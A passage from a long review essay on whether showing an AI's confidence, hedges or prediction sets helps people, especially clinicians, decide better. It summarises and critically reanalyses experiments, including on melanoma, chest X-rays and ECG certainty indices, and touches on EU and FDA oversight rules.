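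They also object that the 2025 draft relies on overall accuracy, results for patient subgroups and summaries of how a model was built and tested. The draft doesn't require calibrated confidence for each decision or a distinction between types of uncertainty. Overall accuracy can't replace either, as the constant agent in the first section showed.

The rules may still change. Stanford HAI, the university institute that published the monitoring brief, also lists an October 2026 response by Stanford scholars to an FDA request for views on medical devices that use generative AI. The monitoring brief recommends that policymakers consider making vendor support for performance monitoring a condition of deployment.

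Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't mention confidence scores, calibration or a maximum rate of false alarms. A confidence display could help a developer meet these requirements, but a display that produced 98 false warnings for every 16 true ones might make effective oversight harder.

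These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act as adopted in 2024 put many medical devices in that group, so European clinicians may have to wait until August 2028 for the protections of Article 14.

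## How people use confidence shown with a single AI recommendation

How a clinician uses a confidence display determines whether it improves her decisions. Most controlled experiments on this come from outside medicine and use AI systems simpler than agents. A person sees one recommendation, usually with some sign of the system's confidence, and then decides. Researchers can give different groups the same recommendations and change only how the confidence appears, so any difference between the groups comes from the display.

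### Four outcomes that studies often mix

Researchers measure several things in these experiments, and some papers call more than one of them trust.

- Reported trust is what people say about the system in a questionnaire.
- Agreement is how often their final answer matches the AI's.
- Appropriate reliance, as before, means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.
- Accuracy is how often the final decision is right.

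A display can improve the first three without improving accuracy. In this invented example, people answer 100 four-option questions, and the AI is right on 60.

| | Without confidence | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 100 | 70 |
| Right AI answers accepted | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 0 | 25 |
| Final answers that are right | 60 | 60 |

With the display, people's agreement with the AI is closer to its real success rate, and they rely on it appropriately for 80 questions (55 + 25) instead of 60. Reported trust also looks better if they say they now know when to trust it. But they get no more questions right overall. They lose five right answers by rejecting them, and they correct only five of the 25 wrong answers they reject, because the questions that are hard for the AI are also hard for them. Similarly, a clinician can rightly distrust the agent's 20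 mg recommendation but then prescribe 5 mg when the right dose is 10 mg.

On a yes-or-no question, relying on the AI appropriately means answering correctly, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. Even then, people can follow the AI's confidence closely without becoming more accurate if they can't tell which of its low-confidence answers are wrong.

### Confidence as a number

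In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback. For each of 40 further cases, they made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people, and these figures were well calibrated. On their own, the participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%.

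People who saw the confidence figure took the AI's prediction more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see the figure switched to the AI's prediction about equally often at every confidence level. The display therefore changed reliance as a designer would want, but the final predictions were not significantly more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both the AI and the participants. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so there was little to gain from switching. When it wasn't, their own predictions were slightly less accurate than the AI's, so relying on them didn't help. The researchers also tried to give some participants an advantage by showing them the person's marital status and telling them that their version of the AI lacked it. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the AI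 was almost as accurate without that fact (83%) as with it (84%). Each of the eight groups had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), cited in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), found that numerical confidence improved people's performance at other tasks, including judging sentiment and answering questions. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that in a cooperative question-answering task, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and its effect depended a lot on the quality of the accompanying explanation.

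Explaining why an AI is uncertain may add little to showing its confidence as a number. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with about 200 people. Some saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, some saw an explanation of its verdict, and the rest saw neither. The explanations made no difference to how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. The AI's level of certainty made a small difference. On a seven-point scale, people's average confidence was about 5.9 when the AI was certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was not. These are all self-reports, so the explanations may still have helped people decide, and the prescribers in the previous section may have good reason to want them.

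### Confidence in words

A language model can also express doubt in the sentence that gives the answer, and small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the gap between "pretty" and "fairly" may be chance, but the gap between 4% and 92% is too large to be chance.

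People have trouble judging from a model's usual writing whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right, which they tended to overestimate. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers.

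In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For those responses, people's estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This selection simulates a system that chooses its wording to suit its confidence, but participants did not use such a system.

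Better estimates didn't help participants answer more accurately. The experiments with four-option questions also asked participants for their own answer, and participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants had no specialist knowledge of the subjects, so they could recognise a doubtful answer but had no way of finding a better one.

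Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most of them couldn't answer from memory, and let them use any source, including a web search. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. One of these groups saw answers without hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…").

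| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| General hedges | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with plain answers. The smaller changes with general hedges could be chance.

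Since the hedges were random, they didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so people must have gained from being more careful. The first-person group ran their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. The caution also seems to have spread to answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, this group was right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge.

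Extra caution helps when people have a better source than the AI, as they did here. The AI was right on half the questions, while people without it, who nearly always searched for themselves, got 74% right. If the last two columns of the table also held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get about 83% right with plain answers and 86% with first-person hedges, compared with 77% without the AI. The hedges would add about three points instead of eight or nine.

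Reported trust was a poor guide to these effects. Users rated the system almost equally trustworthy with plain answers (3.90 out of 5) and first-person hedges (3.86), but their willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91. A company that judged the hedges by willingness to use the system might remove them even though they made users more accurate.

### Hedges in the right place

Hedges that appear only on wrong answers should work better than random ones, and Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested how much better in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). In their puzzle, a person describes a piece, and an AI tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones and place it. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of single moves, only about 36% of them right, and asked whether they would accept the move. Participants knew which piece the person wanted, but in four of the five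 groups they couldn't see which one the AI had placed.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

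With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. An exact description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with the piece they wanted. A prescription renewal agent could similarly give the clinician details to check by naming the patient, date of birth, drug and dose. A message that said only "renewed as requested" would give the clinician nothing to check.

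People improved further when hedges appeared only on wrong moves, and did about as well as those who could see the board. The researchers used the correct answers to place these hedges, so no real system could do the same.

When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges using the AI's own uncertainty instead, 29 fell on wrong moves and 13 on right ones. About 64% of all moves were wrong, compared with 69% of the hedged ones, so the hedges were hardly better targeted than random ones. People accepted right moves that got a hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. They accepted wrong moves without a hedge slightly more often than the description-only group did (62% against 56%), possibly because they took the missing hedge as reassurance. The overall differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment shows no benefit from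 these hedges but doesn't prove that they did harm.

Random hedges helped people answer medical questions, but hedges of similar quality didn't help them judge puzzle moves. One likely reason is that people with a medical question could search for the answer. In the puzzle, they could say they would ask the AI to explain, but they never got a reply, so they couldn't learn more when they doubted a move. A clinician who sees a hedge may also need a quick way to check the recommendation, such as a link to the kidney result.

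### Sets of possible answers

A conformal set, described earlier, shows doubt by listing more than one answer. It might list one answer for an easy case and five for a hard one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets that had the same coverage guarantee but listed the same number of answers for every case. The trial supports varying the size of the set with the AI's uncertainty, but it doesn't show that a set is better than one recommendation with a percentage.

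*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared conformal sets with the AI's single best guess and with a fixed number of its top guesses. On easy images, people were no more accurate with conformal sets than with the other displays, and sometimes less accurate. Conformal sets, especially small ones, had some advantage on images unlike the AI's training data. This makes sense if extra options mostly distract people when the best guess is right, and help when it's wrong and the right answer is on a short list. The coverage guarantee is least secure on these unfamiliar images, however.

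Another, more basic problem is that, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, the best way to use a set is underdefined, whereas a decision-maker can combine a calibrated probability directly with the loss from each outcome. Suppose the clinician sees a set with 10 mg and 20 mg, whose underlying probabilities might be 88% and 4%, or 46% each. If wrongly prescribing 10 mg has a loss of 20 and phoning the patient to settle the matter has a loss of 5, she should prescribe 10 mg in the first case (an expected loss of 0.12 × 20 = 2.4) and phone in the second (0.54 × 20 = 10.8). But she would see the same set in both cases. The set also doesn't show when she should choose a dose outside it because she has information that the agent lacks.

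### When the displayed confidence is wrong

So far, the confidence figures shown have mostly been roughly right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can correct for an AI whose confidence is systematically off. The 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots for a second, saw the AI's choice of the most common colour and its confidence, judged whether the choice was right, and got immediate feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Each participant worked with one of four AIs, all of which were correct half the time.

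| AI's confidence | Judgements right, trials 1–10 | Judgements right, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident AI misled people at first. In the first ten trials, they judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right, but by the last ten this had fallen to 19%. Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a simple model. If the AI reports confidence c, the person treats it as a probability v of being right, where

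log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. On average, people started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they treated a reported confidence of 50% as about 65%. After each trial, the model adjusts b and w in proportion to the gap between v and the actual outcome. A person can correct for an overconfident AI mainly by lowering b.

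A reversed signal requires a negative w, which is harder to learn. In the group shown reversed confidence, 44% of participants were right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. On average, these participants had stopped responding to the confidence (w was about zero) instead of learning to read it backwards. Real agents can also have reversed confidence, as Llama did in the household game.

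Clinicians would find miscalibration much harder to correct for than participants in this experiment did. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal user would have correctly judged 97% of them, far more than real agents' confidence estimates allow. Participants also got feedback after every trial, which clinicians rarely would.

Confidence that is too low can also reduce accuracy. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance* (2024), an underconfident AI led people to disregard advice they should have taken, so the advice improved their accuracy less. If a renewal agent reports 60% confidence for doses that are right 95% of the time, the clinician could change or recheck correct doses.

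Seeing an AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own decisions. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that users' self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence, and that the shift could persist after the AI was gone. The shift was smaller when users were told immediately whether their decisions were right. A clinician who works with an overconfident agent might therefore become too sure of her own judgement, which she needs to catch the agent's mistakes.

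### When calibrated confidence still misleads

People's confidence in their own judgment also affects how they use the AI's confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence people had before seeing the AI's answer cut their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that combining the two kinds of confidence can lead to poor decisions even when the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person is sensible.

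Suppose the clinician considers 200 proposed doses and notes whether she is sure each one is right before she sees the agent's confidence. (The numbers are invented.)

| Agent's confidence | Clinician beforehand | Doses | Doses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Unsure | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| 60% | Sure | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| 80% | Unsure | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| 80% | Sure | 50 | 35 (70%) |

The agent is calibrated, because 60 of the 100 doses it recommends with 60% confidence are right, as are 80 of the 100 it recommends with 80% confidence. But when the clinician is already sure, the dose is less likely to be right if the agent is more confident. This could happen if both are sure because they read the same outdated chart entry. When she is sure and the agent isn't, she may have learned something from the patient that isn't in the chart.

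If approving a right dose gains 1 unit and approving a wrong one loses 3, she should approve only doses that are at least 75% likely to be right. The best policy is to approve the doses in the two middle rows, for a gain of 10 + 30 = 40 units. But a sensible person is more willing to approve when the agent's confidence or her own is higher. If she approves the doses in either middle row, she will also approve those in the last row, where both are at least as confident, and lose 10 units. The most she can gain is therefore 40 − 10 = 30 units.

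Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a policy monotone if higher confidence never makes the person less willing to act. They prove that a monotone policy can come close to the best possible result if the AI's confidence is aligned with the person's, which means that

Pr(Y = 1 | b, h) ≤ Pr(Y = 1 | b′, h′) whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′,

allowing for small violations. Here b is the AI's confidence, h is the person's before she sees it, and Y = 1 if the answer is right. In the table, the last row breaks this condition.

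Their remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. The agent would then show 40%, 80%, 90% and 70% for the four rows. A clinician who approved everything at 75% or above would approve only the two middle rows and get the full 40 units.

The researchers tested the argument on records of people's confidence before and after AI advice. People's confidence after the advice rose steadily with the AI's, whatever their own had been before, which suggests that they use monotone policies. The researchers also found violations of alignment in three tasks, involving art, sarcasm and census data. The results in those tasks were consistent with their proof that monotone policies fall short when alignment is violated. This evidence supports their explanation of the problem more directly than it supports the remedy.

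To use the remedy, a clinic would need to record the clinician's confidence before she sees the agent's, and it would need enough past cases at each combination of the two. It might have to repeat the calibration if working with the agent changed her confidence, as the experiment by Li and colleagues suggests it could. She would also have to judge every dose herself first, which would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

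## Whether displayed uncertainty changes clinicians' decisions

Clinicians who doubt an AI's recommendation often know enough to find a better answer, unlike many participants in the experiments above, so showing them the AI's confidence might help them more. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice and found only two that tested the effect of showing the AI's certainty. According to the review, the first study found that showing certainty improved diagnosis overall, although clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain. The second found that explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. The two studies support weaker conclusions than the review draws from them, and the main result of the first seems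 to point in the opposite direction.

The count of two also depends on the review's rules. Jackson and colleagues searched for papers up to 1 May 2025 and required at least 30 clinicians per study. In the last stage of screening, they dropped 222 papers for having too few participants, and some of those may have tested an uncertainty display.

### Measuring a change in a decision

For a yes-or-no decision, researchers can count how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer after seeing it. For a dose, they can calculate the weight on advice:

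weight = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose).

If the clinician would have prescribed 10 mg, the agent recommends 20 mg, and she then prescribes 15 mg, the weight is 5/10 = 0.5.

A good display should raise the weight clinicians give to correct advice and lower the weight they give to wrong advice, but an average over all cases can hide both changes. Suppose that 80% of the agent's recommendations are correct and that clinicians give all of them a weight of 0.5. With a confidence display, the weight rises to 0.6 for correct recommendations and falls to 0.1 for wrong ones. The display has helped, but the average weight is still 0.5 (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1).

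Few studies of clinicians go into this much detail. Of the 18 studies in the review that looked at what clinicians did with the advice, seven measured switching or weight on advice. Two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice, which is the most direct measure of automation bias.

A test of an uncertainty display also needs a comparison group that sees the AI's advice without its confidence, rather than one that works without AI.

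### A certainty index for heart attacks

The first of the two studies, *SPICED-ACS* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues, 2019), did have such a comparison. In an online survey, 91 clinicians each checked 36 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, for a STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Ambulance staff were the largest group, followed by doctors from outside cardiology. Twelve ECGs showed a STEMI, 12 were normal, and 12 were abnormal but didn't meet the criteria for a STEMI. All came with the same short story about a 45-year-old man with sudden chest pain. Most also came with a "certainty index for a STEMI", a percentage that the researchers had made up, and the rest had no index.

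Knoery and colleagues report that an index raised the odds of a right answer by about 6% (odds ratio 1.063), and the published abstract of *SPICED-ACS* gives the same figure. But according to the counts in the paper, clinicians did worse with an index, getting 1,868 of 2,535 ECGs right (73.7%), compared with 574 of 727 (79.0%) without one.

The figure of 1.063 appears to come from a reversed comparison. An index accompanied 667 of the 820 wrong answers (81.3%) and 1,868 of the 2,442 right answers (76.5%), and 1.063 is the first share divided by the second. The usual odds ratio, calculated from the same counts, is 0.75, which means the odds of a right answer were lower with the index. Cardiology doctors were the only professional group with a statistically significant reported gain, but if the researchers calculated that result in the same way, these doctors also did worse with the index.

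The table shows accuracy at each level of the index. The last three percentages are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, and together they reproduce the total of 1,868 correct answers.

| Index shown | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 79% |
| Low (0–20%) | 815 | 81% |
| Medium (30–60%) | 906 | 75% |
| High (80–100%) | 814 | 65% |

Knoery and colleagues suggest that a high index led to automation bias, while a low one made clinicians look more carefully. The difference between a high index and no index is too large to be chance, but the display may not be the cause. The totals fit a survey in which every clinician saw eight ECGs with no index, nine with a low one, ten with a medium one and nine with a high one, with 14 answers missing. This suggests that each ECG had the same index for everyone, so the ECGs with a high index may have been harder to read. With only nine ECGs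 in a group, a single ECG that 20% of clinicians read correctly instead of 80% would lower the group's average by almost seven points.

The study's own results are also evidence against automation bias. If clinicians had followed the index, they should have done better when it pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to the wrong one, but Knoery and colleagues found no significant difference. They acknowledge that clinicians may have ignored the index. That would have been reasonable, because among the answers for which the researchers classified the index, it was incorrect for 1,086 and correct for 906.

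The label "low certainty" is also misleading, because an index of 5% for a STEMI is a highly confident prediction that there isn't one. The computer's predictions were most uncertain in the medium range, where clinicians did slightly worse than with no index. The 81% for a low index therefore doesn't show that clinicians benefit from seeing an AI's uncertainty.

A stronger test would randomly choose, for each ECG, which clinicians see the diagnostic software's real confidence score. Differences in difficulty between ECGs would then average out.

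### Random confidence on chest X-rays

The second study in the review by Jackson and colleagues was a randomised experiment with 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI, and could accept, change or reject it. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, and it always came with a confidence figure between 65% and 94%. Because no group saw the advice without a confidence figure, the experiment can't show whether displaying one helps.

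The groups differed in the explanation they saw. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis, while the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

| Explanation | Physicians right when the advice was right | Physicians right when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 93% | 24% |
| Comparison with a typical case | 85% | 26% |

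The effect of the AI's confidence level depended on whether the physician was a radiologist. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with a comparison only if the AI's confidence was below 80%. For the other physicians, boxes were better only if the confidence was 80% or higher. The review says that experts benefited from explanations of low-certainty advice, but everyone in the experiment got an explanation, so the finding is about which of the two types works better.

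When confidence was low, the researchers also drew less precise boxes and chose less obvious comparison images, so a physician who saw 70% instead of 90% also got a vaguer explanation. Radiologists may have managed with a rough box while the other physicians needed a precise one, which could explain the result even if nobody paid attention to the percentage.

The researchers assigned the percentage at random, so it could not help physicians decide which advice to trust. It averaged about 80%, close to the 75% of advice that was right, but its AUROC was 0.5. The confidence level had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their diagnoses. This makes sense for a random number, but physicians might respond differently to a confidence score that separated right advice from wrong.

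The large drop in accuracy with wrong advice is more informative, although the experiment didn't measure how accurate physicians would have been without advice. The displayed confidence was never below 65%, even for wrong advice, so it gave physicians little reason to doubt the advice.

### Confidence in melanoma diagnoses

Outside the review, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to comparing the same kind of AI help with and without displayed certainty. In three phases, 116 clinicians judged whether images of skin lesions showed melanoma or harmless moles. They worked alone in the first phase and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw the AI's confidence and an explanation that listed features of the lesion and marked where they were.

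Average accuracy, weighting melanomas and moles equally, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with the AI's diagnosis, explanation and confidence. The diagnosis alone added about six points, and the explanation and confidence together added less than one more, which could be due to chance.

The study also asked clinicians to score their confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the AI's.

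| Average score | AI confident | AI uncertain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own confidence, AI's certainty hidden | 7.54 | 7.47 | 0.07 |
| Own confidence, AI's certainty shown | 7.82 | 7.69 | 0.13 |
| Trust in AI, AI's certainty hidden | 6.74 | 6.67 | 0.07 |
| Trust in AI, AI's certainty shown | 6.95 | 6.96 | −0.01 |

Clinicians were slightly more confident when the AI was confident, and the difference of 0.13 points was statistically significant. But about half of this difference was present even when clinicians couldn't see the AI's certainty, perhaps because the lesions that were hard for the AI also looked hard to people. The remaining 0.06 points might come from the display or from the explanations, which Chanda and colleagues introduced at the same time. The significance test also treated the 1,714 scores as independent, although each clinician contributed about 15 of them.

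A change this small would affect few decisions. Suppose a dermatologist asks for a second opinion whenever her confidence is below 7. If seeing the AI's uncertainty lowers her confidence by 0.13, her decision changes only for lesions she would otherwise have scored between 7 and 7.13.

A large drop in a clinician's confidence wouldn't show that her decisions had improved, because she might have become less sure of correct diagnoses. A display could also improve her decisions without changing her confidence, if the uncertainty shown made her look again and she ended up just as sure of a better answer. To find out whether a display improves decisions, researchers would need to compare how often clinicians reject the AI's wrong diagnoses and accept its right ones, with and without the display.

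In the third phase, clinicians' confidence rose by about 12% on average and their trust in the AI by about 18%, without a clear improvement in accuracy. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often. When the AI was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 68%, though this increase could be due to chance. Every clinician went through the phases in the same order, so practice may account for some of these changes.

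### Explanations can work against the warning

The melanoma study and the chest X-ray experiment both combined the AI's confidence with an explanation. A designer might do the same, since a clinician who sees "60%" will want to know why, but an explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing.

Thirteen studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. Explanations of wrong advice also had mixed effects. In two studies, they made clinicians trust the AI less, presumably because they exposed the mistake. In three others, they led clinicians to accept the wrong advice more often. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians who saw boxes accepted advice more readily and after less thought, whether it was right or wrong.

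Suppose the renewal agent shows 60% confidence in a dose, followed by a fluent paragraph on why 10 mg suits the patient. The number might make the clinician hesitate, but the paragraph might reassure her. An explanation of the doubt, such as "the chart has no kidney result from the past year", would give her a reason to hesitate and something to check.

Doctors express uncertainty with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested language model answers in this format with radiologists in a 2026 experiment, which the trade publication HealthManagement.org describes in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. Radiologists did best, and relied on the model more appropriately, when it laid out its reasoning step by step. A differential diagnosis increased the risk that they would follow a wrong suggestion.

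The experiment varied the format of the explanation, not a confidence score, so it doesn't show how radiologists would respond to a list with probabilities. It does cast some doubt on whether showing competing options helps, although most prescribers in the survey described earlier wanted to see them. A list shows a clinician the alternatives, but she may still pick a wrong one because it looks plausible in a familiar format. Step-by-step reasoning gives her more chances to notice a mistaken observation.

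The wording of the recommendation can matter too. One study in the review found that clinicians agreed with an AI more often when its output was an instruction than when it only described the situation. When the renewal agent's confidence is low, showing "the last prescription was for 10 mg, and the kidney result is missing" may therefore be safer than showing "prescribe 10 mg (60% confident)", although the study didn't test recommendations with confidence scores.

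### Which clinicians follow wrong advice

Jackson and colleagues report that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that measured this. Clinicians agree with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and are usually less confident in their decisions after receiving wrong advice, but this often isn't enough to keep their performance from dropping.

In two studies, experts were less likely than other clinicians to follow wrong AI advice, and in four of the five studies of attitudes, experts trusted the AI less or found it less helpful. But they may also reject advice that would have improved their decisions. AI advice helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine of 17 performance comparisons, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two.

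A confidence display would have to work differently for these groups. An expert who tends to ignore the AI could gain most from a high confidence score that makes her reconsider her own mistaken diagnosis, while a less experienced clinician could gain most from a low score that stops her from accepting the AI's mistaken one. The less experienced clinician would also need someone to ask, because rejecting a low-confidence answer helps only if her own answer is more likely to be right.

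Clinicians' confidence in themselves has a similar effect. In one study, more confident clinicians were less susceptible to wrong advice, and in two others, less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. One of the review's sources, a study of skin cancer diagnosis, advises experts to ignore the AI when they are confident in their initial diagnosis. This works only if their confidence is accurate. Jackson and colleagues conclude that trust looks roughly appropriate for groups, since experienced clinicians trust the AI less and have less to gain from it, but that individuals often can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

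The remedy for poorly aligned confidence in the previous section requires clinicians to decide before they see any advice. But in the only study in the review that compared the two orders, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. This might depend on how accurate the AI is, since a clinician who anchors on a mostly reliable system will usually be right, although its rare errors are then harder to catch.

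Time pressure also increases reliance on AI. In one experiment on diagnosing lung cancer, time limits made physicians less accurate without AI, but with AI they did as well as physicians who had no limit. However, a hurried clinician has less time to investigate when the AI is uncertain, so a warning that calls for a long check may have little effect.

### Learning from outcomes that contradict the AI

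Clinicians might learn from experience that an agent is sometimes wrong and adjust, whatever the screen shows. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 105 practising physicians, who had 13 years' experience on average. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with the same invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

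The labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. Effectiveness was defined as the difference between these two rates, on a scale from 0 to 100, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50.

| AI's label | Patients treated | Judged effectiveness | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |

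The physicians' choices made the labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover (0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20%), compared with about 48% of the "less sensitive" ones. The whole difference comes from treating one group more often. A physician would notice this only by comparing treated and untreated patients within each group.

In the highly sensitive group, physicians also had few untreated patients for comparison, on average only about three of those 30. Each had a 20% chance of recovery, so there was about an even chance that none of the three would recover, which would make the drug look better than it is. In the less sensitive group, the average physician left about 13 patients untreated, and the average estimate of the drug's effectiveness was almost exactly right.

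Believing the labels would also have harmed real patients. Going untreated lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so leaving 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated meant about six or seven fewer recoveries. In a second experiment, the drug didn't work at all, and the physicians still didn't realise it.

Vinas and colleagues didn't show the AI's confidence, so their study didn't test whether a warning would have helped. Their results show why a warning might have to come early. Once a physician starts acting on a label, the outcomes can seem to confirm it. The same could happen at the clinic if the clinician approves every high-confidence dose and closely follows up only the others, because she would rarely find errors in the high-confidence doses.

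Lower trust may not be enough to prevent this. At the end of the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who gave it lower ratings did not treat the two groups significantly more alike. A display that only lowered physicians' trust in the AI might therefore not change their treatment decisions. A display that suggested an action, such as treating some patients from each group and comparing the results, might work better.

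These results differ from those of the dot-counting experiment in the previous section, where people learned to correct for an overconfident AI within 50 trials. The feedback there showed whether the AI had been right, regardless of what the participant did. The physicians learned only what happened after the option they chose, and a recovery could have been due to the drug or to chance. Feedback in medicine usually resembles what the physicians got.

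The physicians had no medical history or test results to weigh against the label, so they might be harder to mislead in clinical practice. The experiment also had no group without labels, so it doesn't show how accurately physicians would have judged the drug without seeing the AI's classification.

### From survey answers to patient care

Only two of the studies in the review took place in real clinical environments. Another 26 were surveys, and 17 took place in simulated laboratory settings. In 12 of the 45 studies, researchers wrote the AI's advice themselves, as they did in the chest X-ray experiment. This lets them control what clinicians see, but the errors they invent may differ from those a real system makes.

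In real care, clinicians can also under-use AI advice. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies of live use, one on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children and one on sorting emergency patients by urgency. In these studies, clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation when it conflicted with their first judgement, and patient outcomes didn't change. In the trial at Penda Health's clinics, described earlier, clinicians likewise fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed.

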